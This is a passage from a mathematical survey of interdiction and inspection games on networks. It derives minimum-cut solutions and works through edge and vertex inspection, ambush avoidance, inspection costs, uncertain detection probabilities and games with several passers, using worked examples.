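A maximum flow fills every edge of a minimum cut, so the passer crosses each such edge e with probability (1/p(e))/K. If there is only one minimum cut, the interceptor inspects e with the same probability, x(e), so both players choose e with probability x(e)². In the example, they meet at b→t with probability 4/9 and at a→t with probability 1/9. The interceptor catches the passer in half of the meetings at b→t and all of those at a→t, so the total probability of a catch is 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3.

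Two thirds of all catches therefore happen at b→t, where the detectors are worse. The success rate per inspection is 1/3 at both checkpoints. A manager could not tell which checkpoint has the better detectors from the number of catches or from the catches per inspection.

### What better detection is worth

Suppose the interceptor can improve the equipment on one edge. If the minimum cut C is unique, it remains the minimum cut after a small enough change, so K is still the sum of 1/p(e) over the edges of C. Increasing p(e) on one of these edges changes K at the rate −1/p(e)², and the value 1/K therefore rises at the rate

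(1/K²) · (1/p(e)²) = ((1/p(e))/K)² = x(e)².

The gain from a small improvement in detection at edge e is the size of the improvement times the square of the probability that e is inspected. That square is also the probability that the players meet at e, the only time a better detector helps.

The rate for b→t is 4/9, so raising its detection probability from 0.5 to 0.51 should raise the value by about 0.0044. The rate for a→t is 1/9. Detection there is already certain, so this is the rate at which the value falls if detection becomes slightly less reliable. Small changes on the other three edges do not affect the value.

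The same absolute increase in p(e) always raises the value most on the weakest edge of the cut, because that edge gets the most inspections. Proportional increases favour the weakest edge less strongly. A 1 per cent increase in p(e) raises the value by about x(e) per cent, which is 2/3 of a per cent for b→t.

Larger improvements bring diminishing returns. As long as {a→t, b→t} is the minimum cut, a detection probability of p on b→t gives the value

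1/(1 + 1/p) = p/(1 + p).

Perfect detection on b→t would raise the value from 1/3 to 1/2, a gain of 1/6. Multiplying the initial rate of 4/9 by the 0.5 increase in detection probability would overestimate this gain as 2/9.

Large changes in detection can also change which cut is the minimum. If detection on b→t falls below 0.2, the capacity of {a→t, b→t} rises above 6, and the three-edge cut {s→b, a→b, a→t} becomes the minimum. The interceptor then inspects s→b with probability 2/3 and a→b and a→t with probability 1/6 each. Inspecting a→b was never worthwhile under perfect detection, but here it is part of the only optimal strategy. Further drops in detection on b→t don't hurt the interceptor, who no longer inspects that edge.

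When p(b→t) = 0.2, the two cuts tie and the rule needs an adjustment. A small increase in p(e) raises the value if at least one minimum cut contains e, but a small decrease lowers it only if every minimum cut does. Here, raising p(b→t) from 0.2 increases the value at a rate of (5/6)² = 25/36, while lowering it leaves the value unchanged.

Improving detection on edges outside the minimum cut may not change the value until several edges are improved together. Perfect detection on either s→a or s→b alone would leave the value at 1/3. If the interceptor raises both edges to the same detection probability, that probability must exceed 2/3 before the capacity of {s→a, s→b} falls below 3.

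### What misjudged probabilities cost

The interceptor may have to plan with estimated detection probabilities. Let q(e) > 0 be the estimate for edge e. The interceptor computes a minimum cut C with capacities 1/q(e) and inspects each edge e of C with probability (1/q(e))/L, where L is the capacity of C under these estimates.

The interceptor expects a catch probability of at least 1/L. In reality, a passer who crosses C at edge e faces a catch probability of p(e)/(q(e) · L) there. Every path crosses C at least once, so the true guarantee is at least

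(smallest p(e)/q(e) on C) / L.

The true guarantee equals this number. If any edge e is removed from C, the remaining edges have a total capacity below the minimum, so they cannot form a cut. Some path therefore crosses C only at e. A well-informed passer takes such a path through the edge whose detection probability the interceptor has overestimated most.

The table shows the effect of some mistakes in the example.

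| What the interceptor believes | Inspection plan | Expected guarantee | True guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct probabilities | a→t 1/3, b→t 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| b→t has 0.8 instead of 0.5 | a→t 4/9, b→t 5/9 | 0.444 | 0.278 |
| b→t has 0.3 instead of 0.5 | a→t 3/13, b→t 10/13 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| Every edge has half its true probability | a→t 1/3, b→t 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| s→a and s→b have 0.8 instead of 0.25 | s→a 1/2, s→b 1/2 | 0.400 | 0.125 |

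An interceptor that overestimates the detection probability on b→t inspects that edge too seldom, and one that underestimates it inspects a→t too seldom. Both mistakes make the guarantee lower than correct estimates would, but an interceptor that underestimates still gets the guarantee it expected. More generally, if no estimate on the chosen cut is too high, the true guarantee is at least 1/L.

Halving every estimated detection probability doubles every capacity but leaves the minimum cut and the inspection probabilities unchanged. The interceptor therefore only needs to know how good detection is on one edge relative to another.

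The last mistake hurts the interceptor most. The interceptor overrates the detectors on s→a and s→b, which are not in the correct plan, so the cut formed by these two edges looks best. Checking the estimates only for edges in the resulting plan would catch this error, because both edges are in it. It would not catch the opposite error, where the interceptor overlooks a good cut because its detectors seem worse than they are.

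The interceptor's loss from estimation errors is bounded in general. Let α be the smallest and β the largest value of p(e)/q(e) over all edges with positive detection probability, and suppose the interceptor knows which edges have detection probability 0. On the true minimum cut, each estimated capacity is at most β times the real one, so L is at most βK. The true guarantee is therefore at least (α/β) · (1/K). If every estimate is within 10 per cent of the truth, α/β is at least 0.9/1.1, and the interceptor loses at most about 18 per cent of the value. In the example, the guarantee is then at least 0.27.

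Errors by the passer have the reverse effect. If the passer plans with estimates q(e), and the minimum cut under those estimates has capacity L, the catch probability is at most 1/L times the largest ratio p(e)/q(e) among the edges the plan uses. For example, a passer who thinks the detection probability on b→t is 0.8 takes s→a→t with probability 4/9, so an interceptor at a→t succeeds with probability 4/9 instead of 1/3.

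### Who knows the detection probabilities

The assumption that both players know all the detection probabilities is a strong one. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (2009) describes "a fog of uncertainty" over detection probabilities and other properties of the network in many practical interdiction problems. In Nehme's smuggling problem, the chance of evading a radiation detector depends on the type and mass of the nuclear material and on how well the smuggler has shielded it.

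If the players share the same uncertainty about a detection probability p(e), they can replace it with its average in a single play of the game, because the expected payoff is linear in each detection probability. For example, if the detection probability on b→t is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and neither player knows which, they can use 0.5 and the value is still 1/3. They must average the probabilities before taking the reciprocal, which gives a capacity of 2. Averaging the capacities 5 and 1.25 would incorrectly give 3.125.

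The value changes if only the passer knows which case applies. Suppose half of all passers carry shielded cargo, which an inspection of b→t detects with probability 0.2, and half carry unshielded cargo, which it detects with probability 0.8. The other edges work as before. The interceptor now does best by inspecting a→t with probability 4/9 and b→t with probability 5/9. Passers with shielded cargo always take s→b→t, where the interceptor catches them with probability 1/9. Those with unshielded cargo take s→b→t with probability 4/9 and s→a→t with probability 5/9, and the interceptor catches them with probability 4/9 on either path. The average catch probability is 5/18, or about 0.278, so the passer's private knowledge lowers the value by about a sixth.

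The interceptor may have private information too. *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (McCann and Dahan, 2025) models an inspector whose resources differ in how well they detect illegal items, and an adversary who hides the items across a set of locations. Each player knows only a probability distribution over the other's resources. The adversary chooses hiding places instead of a path, so the minimum-cut solution does not apply directly.

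### Other assumptions behind the formula

The 1/K formula also assumes that the interceptor makes only one inspection and that a passer on an uninspected edge faces no risk. Nehme's smugglers do face a risk, because local police may catch them at a border crossing without a detector. They therefore have reason to prefer some crossings to others even before the interceptor installs any detectors, and the capacities 1/p(e) do not account for this.

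The game requires the location of an inspection to be secret, so Nehme suggests putting an identical black box at every checkpoint and a real detector in only some of the boxes.

Finally, the chance of detection on an edge must not depend on how the passer got there. Suppose the guards at b→t catch half of the travellers who come directly from s, but all of those who come through a. Splitting b into two vertices, one for each group, would give each group its own final edge, but a single inspection would then cover two edges at once, which the theorem does not allow. The passer's two optimal strategies would also no longer be equally good. The mixture of s→a→t and s→b→t would still hold the interceptor to 1/3, but if the passer used all three paths equally, an inspection of b→t would succeed half the time.

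## Inspecting vertices

A checkpoint at a junction covers every road that meets there. In the vertex game, if the passer goes through vertex v, an inspection of v catches them with detection probability p(v). As before, the interceptor can't inspect s or t.

Exempting s and t from inspection makes a large difference. In *Saddle Policies for Secure Routing in Communication Networks*, Bohacek, Hespanha and Obraczka describe a packet-routing game in which an attacker may scan any node, including the destination, with the same chance of success everywhere. The attacker can therefore wait at the destination, and no routing policy helps. In *Path-Planning Strategies for Ambush Avoidance*, Joseph (2005) justifies the exemption on the grounds that both ends of the journey are likely to be heavily defended, so an ambush there would achieve nothing.

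In the example network, the interceptor can inspect only a or b. The paths s→a→t and s→b→t each pass through only one of these vertices, so under perfect detection each player chooses between two options with equal probability and the value is 1/2, as in the edge game. Adding an edge directly from s to t lowers the value of the edge game to 1/3, because the interceptor has one more place to inspect. It lowers the value of the vertex game to 0, because the new edge avoids every vertex open to inspection. If inspectors could stop traffic somewhere along that edge, the network should have a vertex there.

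### Splitting each vertex in two

The cut and flow calculations put capacities on edges. To use them here, turn each vertex into an edge:

1. Replace every vertex v other than s and t with an entry v₁ and an exit v₂.
2. Add an internal edge v₁→v₂ with capacity 1/p(v), or unlimited capacity if p(v) is 0.
3. Make each original edge u→v run from the exit of u to the entry of v, and give it unlimited capacity. The vertices s and t stay whole.

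For example, the path s→a→b→t becomes s→a₁→a₂→b₁→b₂→t. Each path in the original network corresponds to exactly one path in the split network, and the original path goes through v exactly when its counterpart uses the edge v₁→v₂.

The vertex game is therefore an edge game on the split network, with detection probability p(v) on each internal edge and 0 on every original edge. Inspecting an original edge never detects anything, so allowing it doesn't change the value. By the theorem for edges, the value is 1/K, where K is the capacity of a minimum cut in the split network. A cut of finite capacity contains only internal edges, and the corresponding vertices form a vertex cut. So K is the smallest total of 1/p(v) over all vertex cuts.

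The interceptor inspects each vertex v of a minimum vertex cut with probability (1/p(v))/K, and the passer splits a maximum flow into paths as before. If an edge leads directly from s to t, the flow is unbounded and the value of the game is 0. Under perfect detection, K is the number of vertices in a smallest vertex cut, usually written κ. The passer then chooses with equal probability among κ paths that share no vertex except s and t. These paths exist by Menger's original theorem.

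As in the edge game, the answer is wrong if an edge without detection has too low a capacity. For example, if the only route is s→v→t and p(v) is 0.2, giving the two original edges capacity 1 would make the value appear to be 1 instead of 0.2. Aziz and Sørensen, who use splitting to find the minimum-weight vertex cut, set the capacities of the original edges to infinity or a sufficiently large number.

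Szeszlér proves the theorem for directed and undirected graphs. His edge game includes inspection costs, so he can use costs instead of capacities to rule out the original edges. He sets the inspection cost of each original edge to 1 more than the lowest vertex cost, and the reward for a hit there to 1. Even a hit on an original edge then yields no higher payoff than a miss at the vertex with the lowest cost.

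For an undirected graph, he again replaces each edge with two directed edges. The vertex game doesn't need the rerouting that the edge game required, because a path visits the same vertices in both versions of the graph.

Szeszlér also notes that splitting works when the interceptor may inspect either an edge or a vertex. The original edges then get capacity 1/p(e) instead of unlimited capacity. Suppose the edges of the example network have their usual detection probabilities, and inspections succeed with probability 0.4 at a and 0.8 at b.

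| Places open to inspection | Minimum cut | Capacity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges only | a→t, b→t | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1/3 |
| Vertices only | a, b | 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 | 4/15 |
| Edges and vertices | a→t, b | 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 | 4/9 |

When the interceptor can inspect either an edge or a vertex, it inspects the edge a→t with probability 4/9 and the vertex b with probability 5/9. This does better than inspecting only edges or only vertices because detection near a works best on the edge a→t, while detection near b works best at b itself.

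### A bottleneck

One example network has edges from s to a and b, from a and b to c, from c to d and e, and from d and e to t. The passer has four paths, and all of them go through c.

Suppose detection is perfect at a, b, d and e, and succeeds with probability p(c) at c. The vertex cuts that matter are {a, b}, {c} and {d, e}, with capacities 2, 1/p(c) and 2. The value is therefore the larger of 1/2 and p(c).

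| p(c) | Capacity of {c} | Optimal inspections | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | always c | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | always c | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | c, or a and b equally, or d and e equally, or any mixture of these | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | a and b equally, or d and e equally, or any mixture of these | 0.5 |

When p(c) is above 1/2, the interceptor inspects the bottleneck c and doesn't need to randomise or keep the location secret, because the passer can't avoid c. When p(c) is below 1/2, the interceptor instead guesses between a and b. The guess is right only half the time, but detection at a and b is certain, so the interceptor catches the passer with probability 1/2, which is higher than p(c).

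The passer has some freedom in choosing a path when c is the best vertex to inspect. If p(c) is 0.8, the passer may go through a with any probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and the same is true of d. Outside that range, inspecting one of the side vertices would succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. If p(c) is 1/2 or less, the passer must use a and b equally often, and d and e equally often.

Better equipment at c raises the value of the game only once p(c) passes a threshold of 0.5. Raising p(c) from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves the value at 1/2, and any further increase in p(c) raises the value by the same amount. The threshold depends on the detection probabilities at the other vertices. If detection at a, b, d and e succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, guessing between a and b guarantees 0.3, so the interceptor should stay at c unless p(c) is below 0.3.

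The smallest edge cuts in this network have two edges each, so the edge game has value 1/2 when detection is perfect. Inspecting c improves on this only if p(c) is above 1/2. Suppose a team at c can watch only one of the two incoming roads and picks it at random. Then p(c) is 1/2, and inspecting c is no better than inspecting the edges.

### Comparing edge and vertex values

Under perfect detection, the vertex value is at least as high as the edge value whenever no edge leads from s to t. A smallest edge cut has c edges, each with at least one end other than s or t. Choosing one such end for each edge gives a set of at most c vertices. Every path from s to t uses an edge of the cut and so goes through a chosen vertex, which makes the set a vertex cut. Therefore κ ≤ c, and 1/κ ≥ 1/c.

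The vertex value can exceed the edge value by any factor. If the bottleneck network had n side routes before c and n after it, the edge value would be 1/n and the vertex value would still be 1.

With arbitrary detection probabilities, either the edge value or the vertex value can be higher. Suppose inspections in the bottleneck network always succeed on edges but only 20 per cent of the time at vertices. The edge value is then 1/2 and the vertex value is 0.2. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the edge value to 0.1 and raises the vertex value to 1.

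The vertex value is at least the edge value if every edge has an end, other than s or t, where detection is at least as likely as on the edge itself. The interceptor can then move each edge inspection to that end without lowering the catch probability on any path. In a road network, this condition may well fail at a busy junction, where inspectors must watch several streams of traffic at once.

Neither game is more general than the other. Splitting the vertices turns a vertex game into an edge game, and placing a new vertex in the middle of every edge does the reverse if the detection probability at the old vertices is set to 0.

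### Ambush games

Researchers studying ambushes came to the vertex game separately. Ruckle and colleagues had found optimal strategies for some cases of their lattice game, and *Ambushing Random Walks II* (1981) did the same for a continuous rectangle. Joseph judged such exact solutions hard to apply to an irregular city road network. In his master's thesis at MIT, supervised by Eric Feron, he instead placed ambushes at street intersections and computed the traveller's strategy with a linear program.

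Each intersection j has an outcome α(j), which measures how much harm an ambush there would do. The traveller chooses edge probabilities that form a flow of size 1 and makes z as small as possible, subject to

α(j) · (probability of arriving at j) ≤ z for every intersection j.

When α(j) is the detection probability, z is the value of the vertex game. If α(j) represents some other outcome, z is an expected loss and can exceed 1. In Joseph's small example, three routes connect the origin to the destination without sharing any intermediate vertices, every α(j) is 1, and the value is 1/3.

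Joseph also applied the method to a map of Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 50 intersections and 91 road segments. He set α(j) to the distance from j to the origin or the destination, whichever is nearer, because help is further away in the middle of the journey. The constraint lets the traveller use the same few streets often near either end but forces the routes to spread out in between. Some solutions of the program contain loops, which waste time and increase the traveller's exposure to badly placed ambushes. Joseph prevented this by adding a very small penalty for every edge used.

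In 2016, Boidot and colleagues proved that the value is 1/κ when every ambush has outcome 1. They extended the max-flow min-cut theorem to networks with capacities on vertices, and believed theirs was the first complete proof relating ambush games to maximum flows. They also distinguished the result from network interdiction, arguing that interdiction takes place on edges. The difference is slight, since splitting the vertices turns their theorem into a special case of the one Washburn and Wood published in 1995.

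Boidot and colleagues used a linear program like Joseph's for outcomes that vary with location, a case they said has no analytic solution. But for a single ambush at a vertex, a minimum cut solves the game. If each vertex v has capacity 1/α(v) and the minimum cut has capacity K, the expected loss is 1/K. Szeszlér's theorem also covers this case, because it allows any positive reward for hitting a vertex.

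Communications engineers had considered vertices earlier. In 2001, Hespanha and Bohacek linked the interception of packets on a single link to maximum flow in *Preliminary Results in Routing Games*, and remarked that similar results hold for interception at nodes. A year later, Bohacek and colleagues modelled an attack on a node as a simultaneous scan of every link that enters it. A packet that never revisits a node crosses at most one of those links, so the chance of interception is the detection probability times the total flow into the node. This gives a linear program without splitting nodes.

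The vertex game was not new when Aziz and Sørensen remarked that they knew of none in the interdiction literature. Their remark is still literally consistent with this history, because Joseph was writing about ambushes and Bohacek and colleagues about packet routing. In *Nodal Interdiction*, Kennedy, Deckro and colleagues (2011) describe the interdiction literature as concentrating on edges and usually handling nodes by splitting them. They object that splitting enlarges the network and may not be intuitive to a decision maker, and they propose a formulation that represents nodes directly. In the game with one inspection, splitting adds only one vertex and one edge for each vertex open to inspection.

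Models still commonly have the opponent act on edges. *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) models a vehicle that must cross hostile territory while an opponent disrupts roads and other connections. The opponent can attack only these edges, not the vertices, which represent places such as cities and towns.

### From networks to open terrain

An off-road vehicle or a ship isn't confined to a network, and an ambusher can usually reach some distance from a hiding place. *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments* (Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron, 2014) divides the terrain into areas and lets an ambush cover a whole area. In a small example, enlarging the areas changed the traveller's best strategy from three routes with probability 1/3 each to two routes with probability 1/2 each. The same researchers later pointed out that, with a fixed division, the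 answer can depend on where the grid of areas starts.

Their 2016 paper replaces the grid with a polygonal region, which may contain obstacles. The passer crosses the region from one stretch of its boundary to another. The interceptor picks any point and succeeds if the passer comes within a distance R of it.

A cut is now a chain of straight segments from one side of the region to the other, possibly linking obstacles along the way. One inspection point covers at most a length 2R of a segment, so a segment of length L needs L/(2R) points, rounded up. The size of the cut is the total number of points its segments need. If ℓ is the smallest size of any cut, the value is 1/ℓ. The interceptor spaces ℓ points evenly along the segments of such a cut and picks one at random. The passer picks at random among ℓ paths that are far enough apart that no inspection can cover two of them.

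In a straight channel 10 km wide with no obstacles and R = 1 km, the interceptor needs five points to cover the width, at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 km from one bank. The passer can use five parallel routes, at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 km. These are more than 2 km apart, so the value is 1/5. Increasing R to 1.2 km does not change the value, because 10/2.4 still rounds up to 5. At 1.25 km, four points are enough and the value rises to 1/4.

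Because of the rounding, the shortest cut may need more inspection points than a longer one. For example, a cut through four gaps, each R/2 wide and separated by broad obstacles, has a total length of 2R but needs four inspection points, while a cut across a single gap of width 6R needs three.

The formula requires the same reward everywhere. For rewards that vary across the terrain, Boidot and colleagues sample points, join nearby ones into a network and solve a linear program on it. They tested the sampling on a region with uniform rewards where the exact value is 1/5. A grid of 25 points gave a value of 1, and finer grids gave 1/3 and then 1/5. A coarse network exaggerates the danger because it leaves out routes the passer could take. Refining a grid doesn't always help, because the new grid may lose some of the well-separated paths in the old one. In their tests, the computed value sometimes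 went back up. They proved that the value converges to the exact one for networks built by certain random sampling methods from robot path planning.

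## Inspection costs, unknown endpoints and several passers

The minimum-cut solution assumes that every edge costs the interceptor the same to inspect. In practice, a checkpoint on a mountain pass may need a helicopter, while one at the edge of town needs only a parked car. In Szeszlér's game, the costs can differ between edges. The interceptor always pays c(e) to inspect edge e, and gains d(e) if the passer's path uses e.

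If a catch is worth 1 and costs are in the same unit, d(e) is the detection probability p(e), because inspecting an edge e on the path earns p(e) on average. For example, if a catch is worth 50,000 dollars, an inspection that costs 10,000 dollars has c(e) = 0.2. The interceptor's average payoff is p(e) − c(e) if the path uses e and −c(e) if it does not. The value of the game is now the net gain the interceptor can guarantee on average, instead of a catch probability, and it can be negative.

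### The value with costs

For any cut C, let

v(C) = (1 − Σ c(e)/p(e)) / Σ 1/p(e),

where both sums run over the edges of C and every p(e) is positive. The value V is the largest number in a list that contains v(C) for every cut and −c(e) for every edge. Without costs, v(C) is 1 divided by the capacity of C, so the minimum cut gives the value as before.

The interceptor can guarantee an expected payoff of v(C) by inspecting the edges of C with probabilities proportional to 1/p(e). This catches the passer with probability at least 1/Σ 1/p(e), and subtracting the average inspection cost, Σ (c(e)/p(e)) / Σ 1/p(e), from this bound gives v(C). Always inspecting the same edge e guarantees an expected payoff of at least −c(e).

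The passer must keep the interceptor's net gain to at most V. Inspecting e nets at most V if the passer uses e with probability at most (V + c(e))/p(e), so Szeszlér uses these limits as edge capacities. The capacities are never negative, because V is at least −c(e). Every cut has total capacity at least 1, because V is at least v(C). By the max-flow min-cut theorem, some flow of size 1 fits within the capacities, and its paths give the passer's strategy.

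The terms −c(e), which Szeszlér admits look odd, are needed because the rules force the interceptor to inspect something, even at a loss. Suppose two roads join s to t, detection is certain on both, and an inspection costs 0.1 on the first road and 5 on the second. The only minimal cut contains both roads and gives (1 − 5.1)/2 = −2.05. The interceptor does better by always inspecting the first road, which loses only 0.1 when the passer always takes the second. An interceptor who may choose not to inspect can always get 0, and the formula covers this case if the network has an edge that costs nothing to inspect and that no path uses.

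### A cost on one edge of the example

Suppose inspections of b→t cost c and all others are free. The detection probabilities are the usual ones.

| Edges in the cut | v(C) | c = 0.2 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→a, s→b | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| s→b, a→b, a→t | 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| s→a, b→t | (1 − 2c)/6 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| a→t, b→t | (1 − 2c)/3 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.133 |

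If inspecting b→t costs 0.2, the interceptor keeps the same plan as when inspections are free and still catches the passer with probability 1/3. Two thirds of the inspections are at b→t, so the average cost is 2/3 · 0.2 = 2/15 and the net gain is 1/3 − 2/15 = 0.2.

The passer, however, can now cross b→t with probability 0.8, up from 2/3 without costs, because the interceptor needs a better chance of a catch there to recover the inspection cost. One optimal strategy is to take s→b→t with probability 0.8 and s→a→t with probability 0.2.

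When inspecting b→t costs more than 0.25, the interceptor stops inspecting it and switches to {s→b, a→b, a→t}, with the same inspection probabilities as when detection on b→t fell below 0.2. The value stays at 1/6 however high the cost rises. The passer takes s→b→t with probability 2/3 and each of the other paths with probability 1/6, and so crosses b→t with probability 5/6. An inspection there would succeed with probability 5/12, far more often than anywhere else, but would cost too much to be worthwhile.

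As the cost passes 0.25, the catch probability drops abruptly from 1/3 to 1/6, although the interceptor's net gain changes smoothly. A small rise in the cost of one checkpoint can therefore halve the number of catches.

### Searching for the value

A large network has too many cuts to compare one by one. Szeszlér describes a search that tests a trial value ν with a maximum-flow calculation and raises it if it is too low.

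1. Set ν to the largest of the numbers −c(e).
2. Give each edge the capacity (ν + c(e))/p(e), and compute a maximum flow and a minimum cut C.
3. If the flow is at least 1, stop. The value of the game is ν.
4. Otherwise, replace ν with v(C) and go back to step 2.

The number v(C) is the trial value at which C has capacity exactly 1. C had capacity below 1 at the previous trial value, so each update raises ν. Once the flow reaches 1, every cut has capacity at least 1, so no cut can guarantee the interceptor more than ν.

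In Szeszlér's description, the search stops only when the flow is exactly 1, which is too strict for the first round. With the two roads above, the first trial value of ν is −0.1 and the capacities are 0 and 4.9. The flow is 4.9, so this value is already correct, but another update would lower ν to −2.05.

The next table follows the search in the example when b→t costs 0.2. It gives the capacity of each cut in each round.

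| Round | ν | s→a, s→b | s→b, a→b, a→t | s→a, b→t | a→t, b→t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 |

Two cuts tie in the first round. Choosing {s→a, s→b} gives a trial value of 1/8, and the minimum cut at that value is {s→b, a→b, a→t}. That cut raises the trial value to 1/6. The next cut, {a→t, b→t}, raises it to 1/5, and the search ends there.

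The search cannot go on for long, because the sum of 1/p(e) over the chosen cut falls with every update. Here it goes from 8 to 6 to 3. Let C be the old cut and C′ the new one. C′ has at least as much capacity as C at the old trial value, but less than C at the new one. Raising ν by δ adds δ · Σ 1/p(e) to the capacity of a cut, so the sum must be smaller for C′ than for C.

If all the detection probabilities are equal, this sum is proportional to the number of edges in the cut, so there can be no more updates than edges. For unequal probabilities, Szeszlér uses a theorem of Radzik that gives the same bound. The search is therefore strongly polynomial. A binary search for ν would not be, because the number of halvings depends on how many digits the costs and probabilities have.

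### Who bears the cost

To keep the game zero-sum, Szeszlér has the interceptor pay the inspection cost c(e) to the passer. Smugglers receive no such payment when the police set up a roadblock, so it would be more natural for the interceptor alone to bear the cost and for the passer to care only about the chance of being caught.

The change alters the passer's payoff by c(e), which depends only on where the interceptor inspects, so the same paths are best for the passer against any given inspection plan. The interceptor's payoff is the same in both versions. Both versions therefore have the same Nash equilibria, the pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and the interceptor earns V in all of them.

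The passer's payoff may differ between equilibria. In the example, at a cost of exactly 0.25, the interceptor can use {a→t, b→t} or {s→b, a→b, a→t} and earn 1/6 with either. The interceptor catches the passer with probability 1/3 under the first plan and 1/6 under the second.

The passer may have costs too. In the game of Dahan and colleagues, transport costs vary by path and inspection costs vary by edge, and each player subtracts their own costs from their gain.

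### Endpoints that the passer chooses

The interceptor may not know the passer's origin or destination. Washburn and Wood extended their solution to this case. The extension required depends on whether the passer can choose these endpoints.

If the passer can choose among several origins, we can add a vertex s with an edge of unlimited capacity to each origin. If there are several destinations, we can add a vertex t with an edge of unlimited capacity from each destination. The interceptor cannot inspect the added edges. This gives an ordinary game with one s and one t, which a minimum cut solves.

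In the example without costs, letting the passer start at b as well as s leaves the value at 1/3, because {a→t, b→t} still blocks every path. Letting the passer finish at b as well as t halves the value to 1/6. Inspections of b→t, which took up two thirds of the interceptor's effort, cannot detect a passer who stops at b.

Szeszlér also lets the interceptor choose the endpoints and announce them before the game begins. The interceptor then looks for the best cut in the whole network and names one vertex on each side of it. With perfect detection and no costs, the value on a two-way network is 1 divided by the smallest number of edges whose removal disconnects the network. The value therefore measures how vulnerable the whole network is.

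### Endpoints in fixed proportions

Sometimes neither side chooses the endpoints. Suppose that four fifths of the passers in the example must reach t and the rest must reach b. The interceptor can use the plan that is optimal when every passer is bound for t. This catches a third of those bound for t and none of those bound for b, so the catch probability is 4/15. The passers cannot push it lower. If they could choose their destinations, they could hold it to 1/6 by sending at most half of the traffic to t.

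Machado and Sinotti study quotas of this kind with illicit trade in mind, where planners may have estimates of how much each centre produces and consumes. The quotas fix the share of traffic at each origin and, separately, at each destination. The passer chooses which origins supply which destinations.

The passer now needs the largest flow that respects the quotas. Machado and Sinotti add an extra source and sink as before, but they limit the capacities of the new edges. If m is an upper bound on the size of the flow, the edge to an origin with a 20 per cent share gets capacity 0.2m. They then compute a maximum flow. If its size is m, it respects every quota and the value of the game is 1/m. If it is smaller, its size becomes the new bound and they repeat the calculation. The procedure may never finish, but they prove that the bounds converge to the right answer.

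In the worked example, 80 per cent of the traffic starts at A and 20 per cent at B. The successive bounds are 60, 20, 12, 10.4, 10.08 and 10.016, and they approach 10. Every route from A must cross one of two edges, with capacities 6 and 2, so A can send at most 8 units. Those units must be 80 per cent of the flow, so the total flow is at most 10, and the value of the game is 1/10.

Machado and Sinotti leave open how to obtain the interceptor's strategy directly from such a flow, but in this example it is easy to find. Inspecting the two edges with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 catches each passer from A with probability 1/8, and 80 per cent of 1/8 is 1/10. These edges do not form a cut, because passers from B can avoid both. The interceptor does best by ignoring B, a strategy that no minimum-cut calculation on the original network would have suggested.

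Proportions may also apply to origin-destination pairs, for example when 30 per cent of passers travel from A to one particular town. A single flow cannot represent this, because it shows how much traffic leaves A and how much reaches the town, but not how much of the traffic from A goes to the town. The passer's linear program therefore needs a separate flow for each pair, and the limit on each edge applies to the sum of these flows.

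Nehme deals with uncertainty about smugglers in a similar way. Each type of smuggler has its own origin, destination, cargo and strategy, while the interceptor has one strategy against all of them. In his simultaneous game, however, smugglers choose only a border checkpoint, not a whole path.

### Several passers at once

Washburn and Wood also solved versions with several evaders. Calinescu and colleagues consider k passers, each with a given origin and destination, and an interceptor who inspects one edge with perfect detection. The payoff is the number of paths that use the inspected edge. Dividing this number by k gives the probability of catching a single passer whose endpoints are equally likely to be any of the k pairs, so this game has the same solution as the game with fixed proportions.

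The passers' program sends one unit of flow between each pair and minimises the largest total flow on any edge. It has about k variables per edge, so it is small enough to solve. The interceptor again treats x(e) as the length of edge e, and now maximises the sum of the shortest distances for all k pairs.

The passers can draw their paths independently, because the expected number of interceptions depends only on how often each of them uses each edge. This would change if catching one passer counted as much as catching several. Suppose two passers can choose between two separate roads. If they always take different roads, every inspection catches exactly one of them. If they travel together and choose the road by tossing a coin, an inspection catches both half the time and neither otherwise. The expected number of interceptions is 1 either way, but the chance that both get through rises from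 0 to 1/2.

Cuts still give the value for two passers on a network of two-way edges. Let C₁ and C₂ be smallest sets of edges that separate the first and second passer's endpoints, respectively, and let C₃ be a smallest set that separates both pairs. By T. C. Hu's 1963 theorem, the value is the largest of 1/|C₁|, 1/|C₂| and 2/|C₃|, where |C| is the number of edges in C.

Suppose that, in the example with two-way edges and perfect detection, one passer travels between s and t and the other between a and b. The three cuts have 2, 3 and 3 edges, so the value is 2/3. The interceptor inspects one of s–b, a–b and a–t at random, which catches each passer with probability at least 1/3.

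This reasoning fails for two passers on one-way edges. Consider the triangle u→v→w→u, with one passer going from u to w and the other from v to u. For every group of vertices, at least as many edges lead out of the group as there are passers who must leave it, but the passers still have to share an edge. Each has only one path, and both paths use v→w, so one inspection there always catches both.

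Calinescu and colleagues note that the condition can fail with two-way edges once there are three pairs. Consider a network with four pairs, in which two hubs each have a road to each of three towns, six roads in all. One passer travels between the hubs, and one travels between each pair of towns. Every path uses at least two roads, so choosing one of the six roads at random intercepts at least 4 · 2/6 = 4/3 paths on average, while choosing at random among the edges of a cut guarantees at most 1. The linear program still finds the optimal strategies, but the interceptor can no longer rely on a cut to choose where to inspect.

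Calinescu and colleagues also consider inspection costs with two passers on two-way edges, and let the interceptor inspect as many edges as seem worthwhile. Let c(C) be the total cost of inspecting every edge of C, and let the three cuts now be the cheapest instead of the smallest. The value is then the largest of 0, 1 − c(C₁), 1 − c(C₂) and 2 − c(C₃). The interceptor does not need to randomise and inspects either a whole cut or nothing.

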